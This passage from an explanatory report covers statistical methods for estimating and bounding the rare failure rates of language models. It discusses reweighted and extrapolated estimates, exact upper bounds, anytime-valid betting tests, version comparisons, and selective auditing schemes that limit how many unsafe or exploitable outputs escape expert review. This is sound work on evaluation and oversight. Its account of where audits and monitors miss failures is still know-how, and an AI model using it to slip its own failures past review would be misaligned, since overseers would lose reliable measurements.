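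Classifiers decided what counted as a failure in both tests. The method has an advantage if the definition is later broadened, because the same responses still represent the original model. When a broader definition raised the true rate of toxic stories for another prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, the versions that used internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods that had steered their sampling toward the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

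### Extrapolating instead of reweighting

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare two ways of using the same labels. They study a model further trained to avoid an insecure coding habit. They compare its versions from before and after that training to create a family of altered generators. The stronger the alteration, the more common the habit becomes.

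1. At each of a range of settings, generate 50 to 128 outputs and measure how far they have drifted from the outputs of the earlier version. This needs no labels.
2. Use the drift to choose a setting where failures are common but still increasing steadily.
3. Generate 1,024 new outputs there and label all of them.
4. Calculate a reweighted estimate and an extrapolated estimate from those labels.

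The reweighted estimate uses the ratio P(x)/Q(x). The extrapolated estimate relies on the logarithm of the failure rate rising in roughly a straight line as the dial turns, so the team can follow the line back to the real model:

estimated rate = failure rate in the batch × e^(−slope × distance).

To get the slope from the same batch, a program calculates how quickly the logarithm of each failure text's probability changes with the dial, then averages these rates over all the failures.

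In the paper's introductory example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed at a setting of 4.5. If the slope were 2, the rate at a setting of 0 would be 0.121 × e^(−9), or 1.5 in 100,000. A slope of 2.2 would give 0.6 in 100,000, so a 10% error in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked the method against direct counts for 41 failure rates, some of which took more than 100,000 outputs to measure. For 29 of the rates, the model wrote a single expression, and a parser (a program that analyzes the structure of code) identified the failures. For the other 12, the model wrote whole functions, and tests that ran the code identified the failures. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 rates.

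The averages hide large differences between the function-writing tasks. In the table, coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose program the altered generator also wrote.

| Task and training step | Coverage | Extrapolated ÷ direct count | Reweighted ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up encryption, step 10 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Loading a settings file, step 8 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
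| Loading a settings file, step 9 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Setting up encryption, step 7 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Matching text patterns, step 8 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Reweighting is more accurate when the altered generator writes the same failures as the real model. Otherwise its estimate can be far too low, or far too high if one of the missing failures appears with a large weight, like the encryption key in the invented example. Extrapolation usually avoids the largest errors, but its estimate was eight times too low in one case and five times too high in another. On a further task, outside the 41, its estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues now reject any batch in which more than half the outputs fail, a rule they added after making the direct count for that task.

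Calculating coverage requires the large direct count that the method is meant to replace. A big gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, and at step 10 of the encryption task they differ a hundredfold. But at step 9 of the settings-file task they differ only threefold, even though both are far too low.

Making failures more common can also reduce coverage. In a separate test on 35 rates, the reweighted estimates were all within a factor of three at the chosen setting. When the researchers moved the setting three units further, one estimate was 283 times too low because the batch no longer included one text that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a nearby setting.

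### When an expert has to give the verdict

None of these studies used experts to decide which outputs were failures, and an expert might disagree with the automatic tests. For the settings-file task, all 13 failures in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 were programs that loaded the file safely but didn't handle the error when the file was malicious. Failing the security test in this way doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the program. If an expert labeled these cases minor bugs instead of failures, the direct counts would be zero, and the table's ratios for those steps would be meaningless.

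Some of the methods need a manageable number of labels. Kim and colleagues used at least 500 questions in each of ten rounds, for a total of at least 5,000 verdicts. The method of Reichherzer and colleagues uses 1,024 labels and still works fairly well with fewer. With 256 labels, its estimates for 39 of 49 single-expression failure rates were within a factor of three of the direct count, and with 64 labels, 35 were. Plain sampling with 1,024 labels per rate found no failures for 30 of the 49.

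However, each label costs more. When 12% of outputs fail, the earlier cost formula gives about $178 per label, or $183,000 for a batch of 1,024.

Expert false alarms distort the estimate as much as they would in ordinary sampling. In the example with passwords and encryption keys, sound outputs have an average weight of about 1.1. If an expert wrongly flags one sound output in a sample of 1,000, the estimate rises by 0.11 percentage points, about 1,100 times the true failure rate. As in importance sampling, a second expert should check any failure with a large weight.

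An altered generator may also write strange or incoherent text that the real model would almost never produce. The weight of such text is usually tiny, so a wrong verdict on it hardly affects the estimate, but it takes as long to read as any other output. When Angell and colleagues tested for flattery and invented facts, they had a language model rate each response for coherence and counted a failure only if the response passed. This filter would be risky for code, since a clumsy program can still be exploitable.

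Using the weights to choose what experts read is safer. A team can calculate every output's probability ratio before review, then set the review probabilities as it would for an exposure-weighted rate, with the ratio in place of exposure. Outputs with large ratios therefore deserve some review even if they look safe. Each label's final weight is the probability ratio divided by the review probability.

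Experts can't label a type of failure that the generator never produces. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied a related problem in small models, estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and estimated the rate as zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Overestimating may therefore be better than underestimating when auditing a model for catastrophic failures.

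A team can check for some missing types of failure without new labels by taking real failures from earlier audits or incident reports and calculating their probabilities under both the real model and the altered generator. If the altered generator is not much more likely than the real model to write a known exploitable change, a batch of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly miss that change. The team should then alter the generator differently or combine several generators. The check works only for kinds of failure that someone has already found.

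## Upper bounds on the failure rate, and how the goal changes the sample

A developer who argues that a system is safe usually has to show that its failure rate is below some limit, such as 0.5%. An unbiased estimate of 0.29% isn't enough, because the true rate could easily be higher. The developer needs an upper bound with a small, stated error probability. If the developer repeated the whole review many times, a 95% upper bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repeats.

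### The rule of three

Suppose experts read n randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%, since a clean sample would be even less likely at any higher rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 2.996/n.

By the rule of three, finding no failures in n labels gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A security engineer who reads 300 changes and finds nothing wrong can rule out rates above about 1% at that confidence level. Ruling out rates above 0.3% takes about 1,000 labels with no failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against treating zero observed events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

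The 3 comes from the 5% error probability. It becomes 4.6 for a 99% bound and 2.3 for a 90% bound. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records match a description, uses 2.303/n when a sample contains no match, with a floor of 1%.

If the sample does contain failures, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x failures in n labels, it is the rate p at which the chance of finding x or fewer is 5%:

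Σ (n choose k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x.

A computer solves this for p. When failures are rare, the answer is close to a fixed number divided by n.

| Failures found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound × number of labels | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

A uniform sample of 1,000 code changes contains three failures on average, and three failures give an upper bound of 0.77%, more than 2.5 times the true rate. *COIN* (2025), which presents a method for choosing which of a model's answers to accept, proves that the exact bound is valid. It also proves a more general Hoeffding bound, which is much looser for rare events. For 1,000 labels with no failures, the Hoeffding bound is 3.9% and the exact bound is 0.3%.

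The sample size for an upper bound has to include only outputs that could have shown the failure in question. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a checker for AI agents on 271 deliberately altered programs, 209 of them defective, and the checker never accepted a defective one. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 as the sample size and reported an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of accepting defective programs. An outside reviewer pointed out that only the 209 defective programs count, which raises the bound to 1.8%.

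### A stratum with no failures

In about 95% of samples drawn with Neyman quotas, the 423 labels in the Low stratum include no failures, and the usual formula then gives zero uncertainty for that stratum. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/423, or 0.71%, on the failure rate in Low. At that rate, Low would add 0.64 percentage points to the pool's failure rate, about twice the true total of 0.3%.

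Bringing this below 0.1 percentage points takes 0.9 × 3/0.001, or 2,700 labels in Low alone with no failures among them, which would cost about $227,000 at $84 a label. About a quarter of samples that size would include at least one of the ten failures, and with one failure the requirement rises to about 4,300 labels.

The bound is this high because each label in Low represents 213 changes. In a uniform sample, each label would represent 100, and 1,000 clean labels would limit the whole pool's rate to 0.3%. If nobody trusts the score, the bound depends mostly on the outputs with the largest weights. A uniform sample keeps the largest weight as small as possible, so it works well for bounding a rate, though poorly for estimating it.

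Some assumptions about the score would let the team use fewer labels. Assuming that a change in Low is no more likely to be exploitable than one in Medium doesn't help, because four failures in 399 labels only limit Medium's rate to 2.3%, and the labels in Low already limit Low's rate to 0.71%.

A more useful assumption is that at most 10% of all exploitable changes score in Low. Low then holds at most one ninth as many of them as High and Medium together. Exact bounds show that those two strata together add at most about 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, so Low could add at most about 0.06 points, and this bound requires no further labels in Low.

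To test the assumption, the team could collect exploitable changes that people found without using the score, such as those reported by customers or outside researchers, and then score them. If 29 such changes all fall outside Low, the exact upper bound on the share of failures in Low is just under 10%. If one falls in Low, the team needs 46 changes in total to get a bound below 10%. In the code pool the true share is 3.3%, so a set of 29 would have none in Low about 37% of the time. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10% unless the team makes both stricter.

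The test is reliable only if the collected failures are representative. Failures that the scanner itself found would nearly all have high scores, and old failures may not resemble the ones a new model makes.

Another option is to remove changes that can't be exploitable. If a program could verify that 60,000 of the changes in Low only edit comments, the rest would be 30% of the pool, and 900 clean labels would be enough.

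### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. This assumes that estimates follow a bell curve and that the sample measures their spread well. Neither is true when a few heavily weighted failures account for much of the variance.

Suppose Low contains 150 exploitable changes, so the true rate is 0.44%. About half of all samples with Neyman quotas would include none of the 150, and the upper bounds from those samples would average about 0.38%. The nominal 95% bound would fall below the true rate in about 40% of all samples.

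The table compares bounds calculated from the same typical sample, with 36 failures among 178 labels in High, 4 among 399 in Medium and none among 423 in Low.

| Method | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Estimate plus 1.645 standard errors | 0.38% |
| Bootstrap within each stratum | 0.39% |
| Gamma method | 0.91% |
| Bootstrap with imaginary labels added | 0.95% |
| Exact bound for each stratum | 1.4% |
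| Exact bound from a uniform sample of 1,000 with three failures | 0.77% |

The bootstrap does no better than the normal formula, because it can't produce a failure in Low if the labels there contain none. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) includes a candidate bootstrap that adds one or two imaginary successes and failures. The 0.95% comes from adding one failure and one sound change to each stratum before resampling. That figure is more sensible but depends heavily on one imaginary failure.

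The gamma method, which Fay and Feuer published in 1997 for disease rates, also adds an imaginary failure with the largest weight in the design, then fits a skewed curve, the gamma distribution, to the weighted total.

Exact bounds computed separately for each stratum make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The team splits a total error probability of 5% equally among the three bounds, which contribute 0.87 percentage points for Low, 0.24 for Medium and 0.28 for High, or 1.39 in total. This total is cautious, because all three strata are unlikely to be near their limits at once.

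There is little direct evidence on confidence intervals for rare events when some items are more likely to be reviewed than others. The closest is *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), which simulated events that reviewers check at different sampling rates. At the lowest rates, the coverage of normal and bootstrap intervals was as much as 30 percentage points below the nominal level. Intervals based on a gamma distribution had more balanced errors but were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

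Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with 15 to 100 equally weighted items and found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all cases. In comparisons of two systems on pass/fail items, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. For a single pass rate he recommends the Wilson interval, and his software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 labels. With no failures, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84), a little above the rule of three's 3/n. A one-sided 95% version gives about 2.7/n, which is slightly too low.

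The number of failures matters more than the number of labels, so even a sample of 423 may not be safely beyond these limits. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites statisticians who advised against the normal interval even for large samples.

One published interval looks much too narrow. Wei and colleagues estimated that 1.5% of comments on a Reddit legal forum were personal attacks, with a 95% interval from 1.25% to 1.75%. They had 400 labels, 50 from each of eight equal strata, so the estimate corresponds to six attacks. Under the formula in their appendix, six attacks give a standard error of at least 0.57 percentage points, and so an interval at least as wide as 0.4% to 2.6%. The exact 95% upper bound for six in 400 is 2.9%.

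### Stopping early

Labels arrive one at a time, and a team wants to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. But the exact bound assumes the team chose the number of labels in advance.

Suppose a developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. With no failures, the exact upper bound falls below 0.3% after about 1,000 labels. If there is one failure, the developer continues to about 1,580 labels, then to 2,100 with two failures and 2,580 with three, and declares success the first time the bound is low enough. If the true rate is exactly 0.3%, each check on its own has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance of passing at least one of the four is about 11%, and it keeps rising with further checks.

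Anytime-valid tests, which stay valid under continuous checking, usually rely on betting. To test the claim that the failure rate is 0.3% or more, the team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets before each label that the output will be sound, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.3%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20.

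A team that bets its whole stake on every label reaches 20 after about 1,000 clean labels, the same number as under the rule of three, but a single failure reduces the stake to zero. A team that bets half its stake each time can continue after a failure, but it needs about 1,990 clean labels to reach 20, plus about 460 more for each failure.

*Bounded Loops* uses a fixed-sample bound for a finished test set and an anytime-valid bound for a log that keeps growing, and warns against confusing the two.

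### Deciding whether a new version is worse

Developers often need to know only whether an update made a model worse. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, November 2026) applies betting to this question. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy, and developers decide whether it is an improvement, a decline or within a chosen tolerance of zero. If both versions give the same answer, the score is 0 and no one needs to read either response.

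SOLD uses a cheap grader's predictions for the whole pool to estimate the failure rate, correcting them with each human label as in prediction-powered estimation. The predictions also determine which prompts people are likely to label next. Four tests run on the same labels, and each rejects its claim when its stake reaches 40 rather than 20, which limits its chance of rejecting a true claim to 2.5%. A wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true claims, so the total error probability is at most 5%.

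Neyman-style sampling works badly here. Suppose the grader gives a 99% probability that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. The predicted score is close to 1, but the true score could be −1, nearly 2 lower. Neyman sampling rarely selects such a prompt because the predicted variation is small, so a score of −1 would get a very large weight. Every bet has to be small enough that such a score wouldn't wipe out the stake, which makes the stake grow slowly even if no such score appears. SOLD avoids this by sampling every prompt at least in proportion to how far its score could fall below the prediction.

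The table shows how many labels other designs needed for each label SOLD needed. The simulation used pools of 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of five percentage points. The other test used updates of real models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was the grader, and the answer key took the place of human labels.

| Design | Simulation | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
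| Uniform sampling, corrected with the grader | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without the grader | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman | 6.49 | 9.47 |

In the hardest simulated case, the number of labels Neyman sampling needed rose from 1,426 with a 93.3% accurate grader to 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. Uniform sampling with the correction came close to SOLD in the simulation and is much simpler to run. None of the methods made a wrong decision in the 28,800 runs on real question sets.

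SOLD typically needed between 23 and 1,535 labels per decision in the simulation, but the tolerance there was five points, which is far too coarse for exploitable code. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 points and the two versions always write different code, so no task can be skipped. Even if every label shows no difference between the versions, the stake reaches 40 only after about 3,700 labels, each of which requires reading both versions' work on the same task. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the stake can grow, which implies that no choice of tasks would reduce this number much when the two versions are equally good.

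### Four goals, four samples

With 1,000 labels and the same pool, a team should sample quite differently depending on what it wants to know.

| Goal | Where the labels should go | Labels in High, Medium, Low | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate | Where labels vary most, as under Neyman quotas or the square-root rule | 178, 399, 423 | Relative standard error of 24% |
| Bound the rate without trusting the score | In proportion to size | 10, 90, 900 | Upper bound of 0.77% |
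| Find failures to fix | The highest scores | 1,000, 0, 0 | 200 failures found |
| Decide whether a new version is worse | Tasks on which the versions differ, including those where the grader is confident | Depends on the tasks | About 3,700 labels needed for a tolerance of 0.1 points |

A team that wants both an estimate of the failure rate and an upper bound on it has to compromise. A reasonable choice is to make half of the square-root sample uniform, which also protects against errors in an untested score. Reviews meant to help fix bugs need a separate budget.

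### Catching failures in live use

A company may also want experts to catch failures before they do harm. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, October 2026) presents methods that limit the share of a system's errors that escape review when each decision comes with a confidence score.

1. If the score is below a threshold, an expert reviews the decision.
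2. If it is above the threshold, an expert reviews it with a small probability γ, as a spot check.
3. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, so experts review more. When an error turns up below the threshold, it falls slightly.

Over time, the escaped share settles near a chosen target α, however poor the confidence scores are. Its gap from α is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η controls how far the threshold moves. The guarantee applies to the average over repeated runs.

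The methods were tested on two sets of answers to harmful requests that people had already judged, with eight votes from GPT-5.4 as the confidence score. SORRY-Bench has 7,040 responses, 30% of them unsafe, and StrongREJECT has 1,361, 21% unsafe. The escaped share was close to the target on SORRY-Bench and slightly above it on StrongREJECT for two of the three methods.

These base rates are 70 to 100 times the failure rate in the code pool, and the guarantee weakens as errors become rare. With 300 failures and a 1% spot-check rate, the 1/γ term alone allows a gap of 100/300, or 33 percentage points, so 43% of the failures could escape under a 10% target. The spot checks would still use about 1,000 labels.

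Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a variant that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. This limit works at any error rate but is much easier to meet. If 0.3% of code changes are exploitable, approving every change without review meets a 0.5% limit. The analysis also assumes that the expert is always right and that every review takes the same effort.

### Beyond the pool

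Weights correct for how a team chose outputs from the pool, but not for outputs that were never in it. If the pool is a random sample of what a model writes for its users, a bound from a uniform sample of the pool also holds for the model's underlying failure rate with those users.

For a new group of users, the team can adjust the bound only if it knows how much their requests differ from those in the pool. If no kind of request is more than five times as common among new users as in the pool, and the model fails on each kind at the same rate as before, the new failure rate is at most five times the pool's. A bound of 0.77% then becomes 3.9%. If new users make requests that the pool doesn't contain, the pool can't provide a bound on their failure rate.

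A bound on the average failure rate doesn't limit what an attacker can find, because people who want the model to fail don't behave like ordinary users. At a rate of 0.3%, even an unskilled person who sends 1,000 requests like those in the pool has a 95% chance of getting at least one failure. A skilled attacker looks for the requests that fail most often, and the rewording test by Angell and colleagues showed how much more often some requests fail than others.

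A new version of the model needs a new sample. Labels on the old version's outputs remain useful for comparison because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, experts then only have to read the new version's answers. But the risk score may miss different failures in the new version, so the team also has to check Low again.

Small changes can also add up across versions. If a developer accepts every update that is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could raise the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3% without any of them failing the test. Comparing every update with the same early version prevents this, but requires keeping that version's outputs and labels.
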